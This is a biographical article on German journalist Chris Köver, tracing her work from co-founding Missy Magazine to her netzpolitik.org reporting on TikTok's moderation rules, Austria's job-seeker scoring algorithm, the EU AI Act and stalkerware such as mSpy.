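# Chris Köver: from Missy Magazine co-founder to netzpolitik.org editor

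## Early career and the founding of Missy Magazine

Chris Köver (born 1979) is a German journalist who co-founded *Missy Magazine*, a feminist magazine on pop culture and politics, and helped run it for about eight years. She is now an editor at netzpolitik.org, a donation-funded German news site on digital rights, where she writes mainly about surveillance, digital violence and the protection of minors online.

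### Training

From 1999 Köver studied cultural studies in Lüneburg, in northern Germany, and in Toronto. She was a trainee at Zeit Online, the website of the weekly *Die Zeit*, from 2006 to 2008. She began writing there, according to the author's note under Köver and Reuter's *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*. As a freelancer, she then wrote about pop culture, net culture and new technology for *Die Zeit*, its student magazine *Zeit Campus*, and *Neon*, a magazine for young adults.

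Köver was interested in technology before she became a journalist. *Hack's selbst!* (2015), a press release from her publisher Beltz for one of her books, says that she built her first website at 20, that everything on it blinked, and that she spent much of her time online from then on. It also says she envies people who can really program. Publishers often write author's notes to charm readers, so this one is weak evidence, but it dates her first website to about nine years before *Missy*.

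### A magazine for "women like us"

Köver started *Missy* in 2008, the year her traineeship ended, with Stefanie Lohaus (born 1978) and Sonja Eismann (born 1973). Lohaus had just finished a degree in applied cultural studies, also in Lüneburg. Eismann had the most magazine experience. She had been an editor at *Intro* in Cologne for five years, helped found *nylon*, a small magazine on feminism and pop culture, and published the 2007 anthology *Hot Topic. Popfeminismus heute* ("pop feminism today"). *Preisträgerinnen 2021*, the source for these biographies, is a booklet by Stiftung Aufmüpfige Frauen, a Dortmund foundation whose prize Eismann and Lohaus received on the magazine's behalf. According to the booklet, *Missy* was partly a way for Lohaus to become self-employed after university, among young women who shared her outlook. Köver, who was freelancing after her traineeship, was in a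 similar position.

All accounts include Köver among the founders or first publishers, but they differ on whether there were three founders or four. Melanie Trommer's *Feminismus 2010* (2009), an early University of Bochum study of the magazine, names Eismann, Köver and Lohaus as publishers. Gesche Gerdes's *Der Postfeminismus-Vorwurf* ("the charge of postfeminism", 2012) names the same three as founders. Stiftung Aufmüpfige Frauen and the typography site Fonts In Use add a fourth, the writer and dramaturg Margarita Tsomou (born 1977), and the foundation prints a photograph of all four as the founding team. The team probably had four members, three of whom were the publishers at the start. By 2015, Beltz was listing Tsomou as a publisher too.

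On the magazine's early website, which Trommer quotes, the founders said they were making it for women interested in pop culture, politics and style, "women like us". They promised not to publish the ten-thousandth guide to the right diet, the right look or the right life. Their advertising material from 2011 and 2012 described well-educated, fashion-conscious readers aged 18 to 39 who did not see themselves in *Vogue*, *Maxi* or *Cosmopolitan*, and who started companies or bands, knitted, or customised their mopeds.

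The Austrian magazine *fiber*, the successor to Eismann's *nylon*, had covered feminism and pop culture in German since 2002, though only twice a year. Friends of Friends' *FvF Mixtape #131*, an interview with the later *Missy* editor Valerie-Siba Rousparast from around *Missy*'s tenth anniversary, therefore slightly overstates the gap when the interviewer recalls that a German publication with fresh views on feminism had been close to impossible to find. Trommer places *Missy* in the same line as *fiber* and traces that line back to two American magazines, *Bust* and *Bitch*, which grew out of riot grrrl, the feminist wing of 1990s punk. *Missy*'s founders added distribution through ordinary newsstands. In magCulture's *Missy Magazine #30*, the writer recalls often seeing it in Berlin's subway kiosks, next to glossy magazines about celebrities and make-up.

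The concept for *Missy* won first prize in the "Urban Culture" category of a contest run by the online portal Hobnox, and the founders used the prize money to print the first issue, which appeared on 20 October 2008. After that they published the magazine themselves, four times a year. Gerdes puts the print run at 20,000 in the early 2010s, magCulture at about 25,000 for the thirtieth issue, and Stiftung Aufmüpfige Frauen at 30,000 in 2021. By then, the magazine came out every two months.

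Despite the magazine's growth, editorial work at *Missy* did not pay enough to live on, and everyone on the staff needed other income, according to the foundation. Advertising did not make up the difference because, Rousparast told Friends of Friends, large companies liked feminism as a marketing theme but mostly did not want to buy space in a feminist magazine. The editors raised money through crowdfunding instead. Because of the low pay, Köver freelanced, worked on books and taught throughout her time at the magazine.

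### What "feminist pop-culture magazine" meant in practice

Before the first issue came out, Eismann defined pop feminism as the criticism of pop culture with feminist tools, in an interview that Trommer quotes. Her generation had grown up on pop culture, so pop music, television and advertising deserved the same feminist scrutiny as laws.

In the editorial of *Missy*'s first issue, the editors called themselves megalomaniac, presumptuous and immune to advice. The same issue included instructions for gluing on a beard, and later issues explained how to build a single-speed bicycle and bake a vulva out of salt dough. The covers showed unretouched close-ups of women's faces, while other women's magazines ran full-body shots. Many articles let their subjects speak at length in the first person, presenting women as experts without a reporter judging them. Gerdes, who collected these examples,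 treats "do it yourself" as the magazine's central idea and quotes Lohaus saying in 2010 that *Missy* should encourage girls to conquer fields they had avoided because of how those fields were gendered.

The third issue, 02/09, is the best documented of the early ones because Trommer analysed it article by article. Two of the pieces she chose came from the politics pages. Susanne Klingner compared the German parties' offers to women in that year's election campaign: action on pay discrimination, a quota for supervisory boards, checks of collective wage agreements and a tougher equal-treatment law. Verena Reygers was sceptical about President Obama's new council on women and girls, since a similar body under Bill Clinton had achieved little. She supported her view with figures showing that American women earned 22 per cent less than men on average and held 17 per cent of the seats in Congress.

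The other two pieces covered culture. In an interview by Mascha Jacobs, the musician Kevin Blechdom, a woman with a male stage name, argued that being a feminist means making good work and does not require announcing it. Meredith Haaf reported on German roller derby, a contact sport on skates, whose players organised their own events and found their own sponsors and referees. Haaf wrote that feminism in the sport was a feeling about life, not a political statement.

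Trommer criticizes the separation between feminism in the politics pages and feminism in the culture pages. The politics pages cover pay, boards and parliaments, while the culture pages present feminism as something an individual feels while making things. There is no discussion of what stops other women from making them, such as their health, money or time. The political demands assume a reader who works full time or wants to. Trommer also counted about 50 people in the photographs, of whom 44 were women, roughly six were clearly over 35, and only one, Michelle Obama, was clearly not white.

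Trommer acknowledges that four short texts are little evidence for judging a magazine, and that her sorting of faces into white and non-white may reveal more about her than about the editors. Still, the figure of one in fifty is hard to explain away. The editors seem to have moved in the direction she wanted. Rousparast describes an explicitly intersectional approach, which looks at sexism together with racism and other kinds of discrimination, and the founders say that a mainly pop-cultural magazine became broader and more political. It is unclear how much of that change happened during Köver's years at the magazine.

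The British cultural theorist Angela McRobbie had argued that pop culture was replacing feminist politics with individualism and shopping while using feminist vocabulary. The philosopher Tove Soiland made a similar criticism of *Missy*, calling it a pseudo-feminist version of *Bravo*, Germany's best-known teen magazine. Gerdes tested the charge against the magazine's editorials and its portraits of women in theatre and found little of the "postfeminist" belief that women had already won. *Missy*'s editors quoted the philosopher Judith Butler on women's football, warned that romantic love could help keep women down, and described feminism as a movement full of conflict.

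Gerdes's findings are a good answer to anyone who thought the editors naive, but a weaker answer to Soiland, because Gerdes looked at how the editors and artists saw themselves. An editor can sincerely reject consumer feminism and still publish a magazine that works as a version of it. Trommer's reading helps more here, since she rejects the claim that pop feminists ignore money. The politics pages covered equal pay, and the issue also dealt with the economic crisis and women's poorer access to funds in the culture industry.

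In 2008, in another criticism included in Trommer's study, the newspaper *Jungle World* described pop feminism as insecure work disguised as glamorous and sold to women as freedom. This criticism applied more directly to Köver and her colleagues, who experienced such insecurity themselves, given what *Missy* later paid its editors.

### Köver's roles

Köver spent eight years founding and building the magazine and was both its editor in chief and its managing editor, according to *Chris Köver*, a profile by European Forum Alpbach, the organisers of an Austrian conference. However, Stiftung Aufmüpfige Frauen lists Lohaus as managing editor for the whole period from 2008 to 2018. Either the two shared the job for a time or the Alpbach profile uses the English term loosely. Sharing seems quite plausible, since the founding team was small and everyone in it earned money elsewhere.

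Whether Köver is still "co-editor" depends mostly on how her German title, *Mitherausgeberin*, is translated. It means something like co-publisher, and a person can hold it without editing anything. In 2021 the foundation still listed Köver under that title, but said that Eismann was the only founder left in the editorial team and that the other three contributed as freelancers. Köver's author's note at netzpolitik.org describes both founding and leading *Missy* as things she did in the past. Her day-to-day editing had therefore ended by 2021 at the latest, and probably around 2016 if the eight years run from the founding. No more recent source settles whether she still holds the title.

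European Forum Alpbach lists a place in *Medium Magazin*'s top ten editorial teams of 2013 among Köver's awards. The listing does not name the team, but Köver was helping to lead *Missy* that year. *Medium Magazin* is a German trade journal that picks the country's journalists of the year and awards a separate prize to editorial teams. The football magazine *11 Freunde* won the team prize for 2014, as Bertelsmann's *'Journalists of the Year'* (2015) records. The journalism review Message (2013) published a study by media researchers of why three niche magazines, *brand eins*, *Dummy* and *Missy*, had succeeded, under a headline that translates as "rescue comes from the niche".

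### Books for girls, and what they say about technology

Köver turned the magazine's how-to pages into books for teenagers, with Eismann as co-author and Daniela Burger as illustrator. European Forum Alpbach lists two on do-it-yourself culture, which must be *Mach's selbst* ("Do it yourself", 2012) and *Hack's selbst!* ("Hack it yourself!", 2015). The same team also produced *Glückwunsch, du bist ein Mädchen!* ("Congratulations, you're a girl!", 2013), subtitled as a guide to getting by.

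The first book, *Mach's selbst* (2012), has nine chapters, on making music, broadcasting and writing, crafts, protest, "wiring and securing", cooking, repairs, planting, and reacting to things like bullying and racism. It teaches girls how to beatbox, start a blog, patch a tyre and secure their home wifi. In the preface, Burger, Eismann and Köver explain why they think this matters. They write that making things can save money but often doesn't, and that the better reasons are confidence, fun and control over what goes into a jam or what opinion a review contains. They see the largest gain in media, because a girl with her own radio show, comic or record no longer has to wait for a publisher or a label to find her important, which seems to describe *Missy* too.

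The book also answers, in a small way, Trommer's objection that "just start" ignores money and time. Every project starts with a list of how many people it needs, what it costs and how long it takes. The page on choosing an instrument suggests borrowing expensive instruments from a school or an adult-education centre.

In *Rezension von „Mach´s selbst. Do it yourself für Mädchen“*, a review that looks at the book's treatment of gender, Anja Trittelvitz (2013) recommended the book because making things leaves girls less dependent on others and gives them more of a say. She had reservations about the pictures, which showed too narrow a range of bodies and no visibly disabled people. She also objected that the book turned old computer parts into jewellery when surely one could make something else from them, a criticism more relevant to Köver's later career.

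*Hack's selbst!* came out in August 2015. It shows girls aged 13 and up how to program games and animations, build a game controller out of fruit and rig up an electric cat flap. Other chapters cover making YouTube videos, writing for Wikipedia and protecting personal data on social networks. The publisher, Beltz, explains hacking as intervening and improving, and says that only people who are active themselves get a say. It adds that the content would interest boys just as much, but that the book is for girls because of the way it addresses them and the women it presents as role models.

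European Forum Alpbach describes Köver as driven by the belief that people have to understand technological innovation to shape it for the common good. The books clearly reflect the first half of that belief. They treat a computer as something a 13-year-old can open up, and fear of technology as something girls learn and can unlearn. The common good is less evident, because most of the projects concern the reader's own website, data or band. Writing for Wikipedia and organising a protest are important exceptions, but a reader who completed every project would still have little say over how a company or a public authority builds its software.

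Köver's work at the magazine also led her to teach feminist cultural criticism and writing at the Berlin University of the Arts, the Akademie für Publizistik (a journalism school in Hamburg) and several other universities. Stiftung Aufmüpfige Frauen still listed the Hamburg teaching as current in 2021.

### The turn to technology journalism

In 2014 Köver went to the United States on an Arthur F. Burns Fellowship, an exchange for German and American reporters. The International Center for Journalists, which runs the exchange, says in *Twenty-two outstanding reporters selected for 2015 Arthur F. Burns Fellowship* (2015) that it aims to improve what people in each country know about the other and to train reporters who understand relations between the two. Tomas Urbina, a radio producer who travelled the other way that year, describes a week of seminars in Washington followed by two months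 in Germany in *Arthur F. Burns Fellowship 2014, Final Report* (2014). Sources usually give the length of Köver's stay as three months.

In 2015 she became an editor at the German edition of the American technology magazine *Wired*, and in 2018 she moved to netzpolitik.org. If her eight years at *Missy* began in 2008, they overlapped with the start of her job at *Wired*. According to Stiftung Aufmüpfige Frauen, she, Lohaus and Tsomou left the *Missy* editorial team because all three took other work that could support them.

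## Joining netzpolitik.org and reporting on discrimination

Markus Beckedahl founded netzpolitik.org in 2002, sixteen years before Köver joined. A charitable association in Berlin publishes it without a paywall. Unlike *Missy*, which needs advertisers, it carries no advertising. It accounts for its readers' donations in quarterly reports. Companies can also donate, according to the site's donations page, *Spenden* (2023).

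On the same page, the editors write that they do not call themselves neutral. They say they have a stance but report factually, and that they want readers to stand up for civil liberties themselves. The site therefore takes sides in many of the disputes Köver covers, so the leaked documents and the companies' replies are better evidence than its wording.

Markus Reuter, Köver's co-author on the TikTok investigation, had been an editor at netzpolitik.org since March 2016 and wrote about content moderation, disinformation and the police. For their articles, written in Köver's first years there, the two shared a confidential source and published excerpts from internal documents next to their own text. They also asked readers for encrypted tips and warned them not to send these from an employer's phone or network.

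One profile lists Köver's topics as machine learning, digital violence and the privacy of marginalised groups. The current staff biography, printed under the TikTok articles, instead lists surveillance technology, digital violence and the protection of minors.

She also hosts episodes of the site's podcast, *Off/On*. *Alle Artikel von Chris Köver*, the site's list of her articles, includes an episode from around the end of 2021 with Dagmar, a computer enthusiast who went blind in 2007. Dagmar returned to the web with a screen reader and wants people to write descriptions for their images. In *Off The Record*, a series within the podcast, the staff talk about their own work. In *Na, darfst du denn schon auf TikTok?*, Köver (2026) discusses age checks with her colleagues Sebastian Meineck and Ingo Dachwitz.

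### How TikTok sorted videos

In September 2019 the *Guardian* reported on leaked TikTok rules for censoring statements about the Tiananmen massacre and Tibetan independence. Two months later, Reuter and Köver described in *Cheerfulness and censorship* how the company's moderation worked in Germany. They spoke for several hours with a source with inside knowledge of the moderation system, and checked the person's identity and employment contract. They also saw internal communications and several versions of the rules, and set up their own accounts to test whether users could find videos critical of China. To protect the source, they published a copy of the rules rather than the original file, so outsiders could not check the original.

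The rules sorted videos into levels of visibility. Most levels concerned the For You feed, the videos that TikTok's algorithm picks for each user and shows when the app opens.

| Level | What happened to the video |
|---|---|
| Featured | The marketing department pushed it |
| General | Normal distribution, unless a "Risk" tag blocked or slowed it in certain countries |
| Not recommend | It stayed out of the For You feed, but the user could still share it from their profile |
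| Not for feed | It stayed out of the For You feed and was harder to find by searching |
| Visible to self | Only the person who had uploaded it could see it |
| Deletion | TikTok removed it |

TikTok confirmed only "Deletion", "Visible to self" and the "Risk" tags, which it said it needed to comply with local laws. It did not confirm "Not recommend" or "Not for feed", which leave a post online but show it to fewer people. These reach limits are hard for users to detect because the video still looks normal on their own profile.

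According to the source, moderators in Barcelona first reviewed a video after it had 50 to 150 views. Moderators in Berlin reviewed it again at 8,000 to 15,000 views and a third time from about 20,000. TikTok confirmed that German-speaking staff in Beijing took over at night. Moderators each handled about 1,000 cases in an eight-hour shift, or one every 28.8 seconds if they took no breaks. The teams that deleted videos looked only at single frames and turned on the sound only if they suspected something.

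Until TikTok revised the rules, moderators had to throttle criticism of political systems and nearly all footage of protests. After the revision, they could still mark footage of a demonstration "Not for feed" if it might involve violence. TikTok did not answer Reuter and Köver's question about this, saying instead that it did not remove such videos. A tag called "Islam Offence" had hidden content such as videos of two men kissing in certain regions. TikTok renamed the tag "Risk 3.4", but its effect in Islamic countries stayed the same.

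The reporters' own tests are weaker evidence. In September 2019 they searched for hashtags of the Hong Kong protests and found few or no matching videos, perhaps because few people had posted any. But that would not easily explain why some videos, including ones the reporters had tried to upload themselves, became visible after they sent TikTok a press inquiry. In a statement added to the article on 25 November, TikTok denied that it removed or demoted videos for showing the protests, or that any government influenced its moderation.

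Under rules that Reuter and Köver published in *Stop complaining about us!*, moderators also had to keep attacks on TikTok, such as "Only idiots use this app", out of the For You feed. They had to do the same with any video that contained the name or logo of a direct competitor, such as Snapchat or WhatsApp, even if it only appeared in a screenshot of a WhatsApp chat. For indirect competitors like YouTube and Netflix, the rule applied only if the name or logo was visible for more than half of the video. Asked about the rule on criticism, the press office said that TikTok had taken a restrictive approach "at the beginning", but that this was never a long-term solution and the company had dropped it.

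### Hiding people in order to protect them

In December 2019, Köver and Reuter described a rule for users whom TikTok considered "susceptible to harassment or cyberbullying based on their physical or mental condition". Moderators had to mark videos of people with disabilities as "Risk 4", so that only people in the country where the videos were uploaded could see them. For a user in Germany, that cut the possible audience from about a billion people to 5.5 million.

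TikTok placed further limits on users it considered especially vulnerable. Its rules gave facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome as examples. These users' videos got the tag "Auto R" once they had 6,000 to 10,000 views, and the system moved them to "Not recommend" above a certain number of views. TikTok's moderators also kept a list of 24 "special users" whose videos got the tag by default. Some used hashtags like #disability or called themselves autistic in their profiles, some were fat and confident about it, and a striking number had a rainbow flag in their profile or described themselves as lesbian, gay or non-binary. The list therefore went beyond the written rule, since being gay is not a physical or mental condition.

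TikTok never set out its reasoning in full. From the rules and the company's reply, it seems to have gone roughly like this:

1. Some people are likelier to be bullied because of how they look or because of a disability.
2. Bullying harms them.
3. The more strangers see a video, the more bullying it attracts.
4. A moderator can tell from a video who these people are.
5. So TikTok should limit the audience for their videos, whatever the videos show.

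The experience of Annika, a 21-year-old kindergarten teacher on the list, partly supports the third step. Two of her dance videos had gone viral about a year earlier, and her following grew from 800 to 10,000. She then received hate for two to three months, including comments telling her to kill herself. But she also told Köver and Reuter that her new followers saw her as a role model and that this had made her stronger. In its argument, TikTok considers only the harm done by a large audience. Annika, who had experienced both the harm and the benefit, thought the limit was unnecessary and discriminatory.

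Raul Krauthausen, a German campaigner for inclusion, objected to drawing conclusions about individuals from the group they belong to. He said that disabled people, like everyone else, differ in how well they cope with hostility. Even if the first three steps are true on average, they do not justify limiting the audience of a particular person who wants one.

Constantin Grosch of the disability organisation AbilityWatch wanted measures against bullying to restrict what bullies do and to apply to all users equally. He also compared TikTok's reach limit with ghosting, a form of bullying in which people deliberately ignore someone. That comparison is a bit of a stretch, because ghosting is meant to hurt and TikTok's rule apparently was not. His point that disabled people already appear too rarely in the media does not depend on the comparison, and TikTok made them even less visible on a platform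 where they could have found an audience without an editor's permission.

The fourth step is the easiest to reject because moderators had about half a minute per case and often only 15 seconds of video, which is not enough to recognise autism. According to the source, the moderators themselves found this instruction confusing.

TikTok's position has some merit. Catching bullies takes better software and more staff than hiding their likely targets, and a company growing this fast may have chosen the cheaper measure first. But it could have let users limit their own reach, which would have protected those who wanted protection without affecting anyone else. Annika learned she was on a list only when the reporters contacted her.

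A TikTok spokeswoman told Köver and Reuter that the company had chosen the rules "at the beginning" to counter bullying and had never meant them as a long-term solution. She said TikTok had realised they were the wrong approach and had replaced them with more nuanced ones. This was a concession, but the reporters had documents showing that the old rules applied until at least September 2019. TikTok would not say when they had started or whether it had consulted any disability organisations. It had also given almost the same explanation for its rule on criticism of TikTok, a rule that protected no vulnerable people, so the answer sounds like a stock reply.

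The central claims do not rest on the one inside source alone. The reporters had the rules in writing, and TikTok did not dispute that the rules on bullying had existed. The source supplied the number of cases per shift, the view counts for each review, and the claim that staff had complained and managers in China had dismissed the complaints. That claim is consistent with what former employees in the United States told the *Washington Post*. The view counts are probably approximate, since the range for "Auto R" overlaps with the range for the second review in Berlin but does not match it. It is not known how many videos moderators throttled. Annika gained 4,000 followers in the weeks before publication and suspected that TikTok had dropped the list, but the company did not answer questions about it.

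English-language outlets quickly picked up the story. The Next Web's *TikTok limited the reach of users with visible disabilities* (2019), which credits The Verge, quotes a passage of the rules that also covers people with a birthmark or a slight squint. But it merges the two measures, reporting that a "Risk 4" tag also kept a video out of the For You feed, when in the original article only "Auto R" did that. In 2020 the TikTok investigation won the Journalistenpreis Informatik, a German prize for reporting on computer science. Both reporters list the prize in their biographies.

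### Scoring the unemployed in Austria

At TikTok, moderators decided by eye who belonged to a vulnerable group. Automated decision systems are software that uses statistics to score or sort people, in order to guide or make decisions about them. The best-known example in German-speaking countries is a system that Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to introduce nationwide at the start of 2021.

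The system estimated how likely an unemployed person was to find work. People with a chance of more than 66 per cent in the short term went into group A, which the agency thought needed little help. People with a chance of less than 25 per cent over a longer period went into group C, which the agency would pass on to outside providers. Everyone else went into group B and would get most of the support, such as expensive training. An adviser would still make the final decision.

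*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* reports that the agency published an example of the model in which being female lowered a person's score by 0.14. Caring for relatives or children also lowered the score, but only for women, because the agency had found that caring hardly affected men's chances.

If the 0.14 penalty works as it usually would in a logistic regression, it multiplies a woman's odds of finding work by about 0.87. She would score 46.5 per cent where an otherwise identical man scored 50. This small difference can decide the group for people near a threshold. With a penalty of the same size in the long-term model, a man at 26 per cent would be in group B, while an otherwise identical woman, at about 23 per cent, would be in group C. Near the upper threshold, the penalty can work in a woman's favour, because she gets more help if she drops from A to B.

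This partly supports the agency's defence. AlgorithmWatch's *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* reports that Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, told critics that the agency was committed to spending half of its resources on women and that women were underrepresented in group C. He did not deny that the algorithm was discriminatory. The agency also maintained that the scores showed the "harsh reality" of the labour market. According to an official answer published by Parlament Österreich (2021), a probability cannot itself discriminate and can only point to existing discrimination.

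That is a fair description of a forecast, but the agency wanted to use the forecast to distribute help, so people whose chances are poor because employers discriminate against them would have got less of it. It is hard for outsiders to check whether this would have happened to many women, because the agency released only two of the 96 models it said it used, despite promising transparency, as AlgorithmWatch also reported.

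Austria's data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020. It found no sufficient legal basis and objected to what it saw as prohibited automated decisions about individuals. In law, much depended on whether advisers would really decide for themselves or mostly follow the score. The courts then changed direction twice:

- In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban.
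- In December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, overturned that ruling after an appeal by the authority.
- More than five years after the ban, the Federal Administrative Court decided for the agency again and annulled the ban for good.

The victory was of little use to the agency. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the AMS had already been forced to delete the system and its data in autumn 2020, losing work worth about 2.5 million euros. Kopf said the ruling proved the agency had acted lawfully, but that it would not revive the project and that such a system would probably use AI today instead of regression.

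netzpolitik.org followed the case closely. Its keyword page for the agency, *Schlagwort*, lists articles on researchers' criticism of the system, on the ban and on a later careers chatbot based on ChatGPT, which the site called a textbook example of the weaknesses an authority accepts when it uses such systems. Other keyword pages list a report on the first court ruling and a piece comparing the Austrian system with Dutch software that searched for welfare fraud. None of these lists name the authors, so they show what the newsroom was interested in and not what Köver herself thought of the Austrian system.

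### European rules for AI

Köver's byline does appear on a 2021 podcast episode about regulating such systems. The episode covers facial recognition, predictive policing (software that forecasts crime) and opaque algorithms, and its title calls a recent European Parliament resolution an ambitious first move. The heading above the title in *Alle Artikel von Chris Köver* misleadingly describes the resolution as the Parliament's "AI Act". A resolution like this states the Parliament's position and is not binding. The AI Act is a law that sorts AI systems into four risk levels, bans some uses and places duties on companies, and the EU did not adopt it until May 2024.

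Two years later, Denis Glismann and Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* on how the EU was weakening the AI Act. Negotiators had reached a provisional deal the night before, on 6 May. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the deal, systems used in employment, education, migration and policing would have until 2 December 2027, and AI in medical devices, machinery and toys until 2 August 2028. A job-centre score like the Austrian one would probably have fallen under the 2027 deadline.

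The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to an exception for machinery, because people could get hurt when a machine fails. The deal apparently also included a clause that would let the European Commission exempt more systems later without a new law. But companies would still have to register a system in the EU's database of high-risk systems even if they believed it was not high-risk.

The deal also added a ban on "nudifiers", apps that make sexualised deepfakes of people. The subject had become urgent after users of the chatbot Grok made millions of such images without consent within a few days in early 2026. Glismann and Köver point out that the ban would target the providers of these apps, while other European rules require member states to punish the people who spread the images. The text now defined the offence by the lack of consent from the person shown, as experts had long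 demanded. Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance still saw a possible loophole, because the ban protects only "identifiable" people.

AI law does not seem to be Köver's main subject any more. The most recent articles on the site's tag page for the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments behind the deal, are by colleagues such as Tomas Rudl and Muna Turki. The Parliament approved the changes to the AI Act on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026). In late 2026 the Act applies only in part. More of its rules took effect in August, as Bergt reported in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and the ban on nudifiers followed on 2 December, but most duties for high-risk systems will not apply until the end of 2027 or August 2028.

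## Reporting on surveillance and digital violence

Digital violence, or abuse by digital means, includes sexualised deepfakes, online threats, sharing intimate images without consent, and secretly tracking people or reading their phones. Köver has covered it since at least 2019, focusing on violence between partners and former partners.

### Why hate speech is a different problem

In 2024 Köver joined a panel at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, with Asha Hedayati, Sina Laubenstein and the journalist Sonja Peteranderl. The panel's title translates as "Stalking and tracking: why digital violence is life-threatening for women". According to the summary on re:publica's speaker page for Peteranderl, public debate and Germany's planned law on digital violence focused mostly on problems such as hate speech, while technology was also playing a growing part in abuse within relationships.

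Anonymous online abuse and surveillance by a partner need different remedies. Someone who gets threats from an anonymous account needs the platform to delete them and a court to identify the sender. A woman whose husband reads her messages often knows or suspects who is doing it, and there is no post to delete. He may also know her passcode, where her mother lives and when she is seeing a lawyer. The two problems can overlap, for instance when a former partner posts intimate pictures. Köver covers both. In 2026 Köver interviewed Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German organisation that supports targets of online hate, after the United States had barred Ballon from entry.

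Recent figures support the panel's argument. *Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner greift auch mit Technik an* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) reported on a pilot survey of 175 professionals in women's shelters and counselling centres, who said that 51 per cent of their conversations with people seeking protection were partly about abusive uses of technology. The police assume that the internet plays a role in about 13 per cent of partner violence cases.

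Among the cases of digital violence, the professionals reported:

- direct access to the victim's devices or online accounts in 90 per cent
- a WhatsApp, Signal or Telegram account linked to the abuser's own computer in about 25 per cent
- attacks on social media accounts in over 15 per cent, and on Google, Apple or email accounts almost as often
- stalking through smart-home devices in 3.2 per cent

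More than one in five counselling sessions also dealt with location tracking, usually by small devices such as Apple AirTags, which can reveal the address of a secret shelter.

The headline, which translates as "half of all violent partners also attack with technology", goes further than the survey. The professionals counted conversations, not partners, and people who seek help may have suffered worse or different abuse from those who don't. The comparison with the police figure is loose, since an abuser who reads a victim's phone hasn't necessarily used the internet. The people who ran the survey advise shelters on digital violence for a living, so they have an interest in showing that it matters. But they also give good reasons to think they missed cases. Counsellors recognise only the forms they know about, and some victims are too ashamed to mention the abuse. Even if the true share were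 half as large, it would still be about twice the police figure.

Most of this abuse requires no special software. Messaging apps let users link a second device, so someone who gets a few minutes with another person's unlocked phone can read their messages for months. Stalkerware, an app that someone installs on another person's phone to monitor it secretly, can reveal more. A woman called Aiko was stalked by an ex-partner who used such an app to see what she read and typed and where she was. He repeatedly lay in wait for her and followed her as far as China.

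### From PayPal to mSpy

Köver's early articles on stalkerware covered the businesses involved as well as the people who used it. In 2019 she reported that PayPal was handling payments for a stalking app. Experts told her that violence in relationships was an old problem, but that violent partners now had new means of control.

These companies also protect their data badly. In the same year, the security researcher Cian Heasley contacted netzpolitik.org after finding pictures and phone recordings on a spyware developer's open server. He had guessed the address from the way similar apps store their data. Anyone who found the server could access the recordings, which the people recorded had never agreed to. Another app by the same developer had already exposed thousands of pictures and recordings. He had ignored journalists' warnings, and those files went offline only when the magazine *Motherboard*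 published the story and his hosting provider stepped in.

In 2020 Köver wrote about researchers who expose stalkerware, among them Eva Galperin and Etienne Maynier. Maynier warned that technical measures would not solve the problem without a focus on gender-based violence. Even finding and removing an app can put a woman in danger, presumably because the man watching her notices that the data has stopped. The two researchers therefore work with experts on such violence.

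Köver's largest investigation in this field is a series about mSpy that she and Martin Schwarzbeck published in January 2025. The company advertises its app to worried parents and promises complete surveillance of another person's phone.

The reporters worked with already leaked data, including customers' messages to the company. This data very probably came from the mid-2024 leak, which also consisted mostly of support requests. According to *mSpy (2024) Data Breach* on Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their data has leaked, hacktivists obtained and published 142 gigabytes of user data and support tickets. Another 176 gigabytes held more than half a million attachments. The data contained 2.4 million different email addresses. Many customers had asked for help installing the app on someone's phone. heise online's *mSpy*, a report on the same leak, describes customers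 from Europe, India, Japan and the Americas over ten years, including American judges, sheriffs and military personnel.

Support messages are unusually good evidence for this subject because customers who can't get the app to work may explain whose phone they want to monitor, which sales figures don't show. Köver and Schwarzbeck evaluated the data for the first article, *Vom Partner verwanzt* ("bugged by your partner"), and found that the people monitored by their partners through the app were mainly women. Some of the cases were in Germany, where secretly monitoring a partner's phone is illegal.

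The messages can't show what share of all customers spy on a partner, because people whose app worked at once had less reason to write, and many who did write probably never mentioned whose phone it was. The finding that most of the monitored partners were women is more believable, because it fits police records of partner violence. According to the police figures in Schwarzbeck's article, about 80 per cent of the 179,940 victims in 2025 were women.

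The second article reported that mSpy's own support staff advised customers who wanted to monitor their partners illegally. This greatly weakens the company's best defence, that a product with a lawful use does not become unlawful because some customers misuse it, since its employees read what customers were planning and explained how to do it. The reporters also found that the people who profited from the app were hiding behind a network of front companies, so it would be hard for a victim to know whom to sue.

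In the third article, the victims were mSpy's own customers. The company cheated them out of money, and the app often failed to do what the company promised. It is hard to feel much sympathy for men who bought the app to spy on their wives, but parents bought it too.

The attachments in the stolen data leaked in 2024 included nude selfies and photos of credit cards, and some of the people in them had presumably never heard of mSpy. Köver and Schwarzbeck did not cause the leak, and the messages contained evidence of the company's behaviour that it was unlikely to disclose itself. That seems a sufficient reason to analyse them, provided that no victim is recognisable in the articles.

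In April 2025 the two returned to the app and asked why reputable media were advertising it. According to the summary of their article in Ground News' *mSpy*, a post in the *Leipziger Zeitung*, a local news outlet, looked like a product test, listed advantages and disadvantages, and gave mSpy five stars out of five. The outlet earned a commission on every subscription that readers took out through it. Such affiliate marketing is common and legal for ordinary products, but a tester who earns money only when the reader buys has a reason to review the product favorably, and many buyers used mSpy to commit a crime. The *Leipziger Zeitung* continued to advertise it.

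On 5 May 2026, *Vom Partner verwanzt*, an article about men who secretly monitor their partners, received the special print prize of the Datenschutz Medienpreis, a German award for journalism about data protection. *DAME 2025 für KI-Podcast, SWR-Doku, drei Schüler und netzpolitik.org* (2026), a press release by BvD, the association of data protection officers behind the award, quotes the jury as saying that the article shows data protection has to begin within the family.

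### Laws against digital violence

Germany's previous government announced a law against digital violence in 2023. It wanted to help people facing serious online abuse defend themselves, mainly by making it easier to identify who wrote unlawful posts and by letting courts order platforms to block accounts. Köver and her colleague Sebastian Meineck wrote that year about the gaps in the plan. Its main measures were much better suited to abuse by anonymous strangers than to abuse by a partner who has the victim's passcode, a complaint that also motivated the re:publica panel. The coalition broke up in November 2024 without passing the law.

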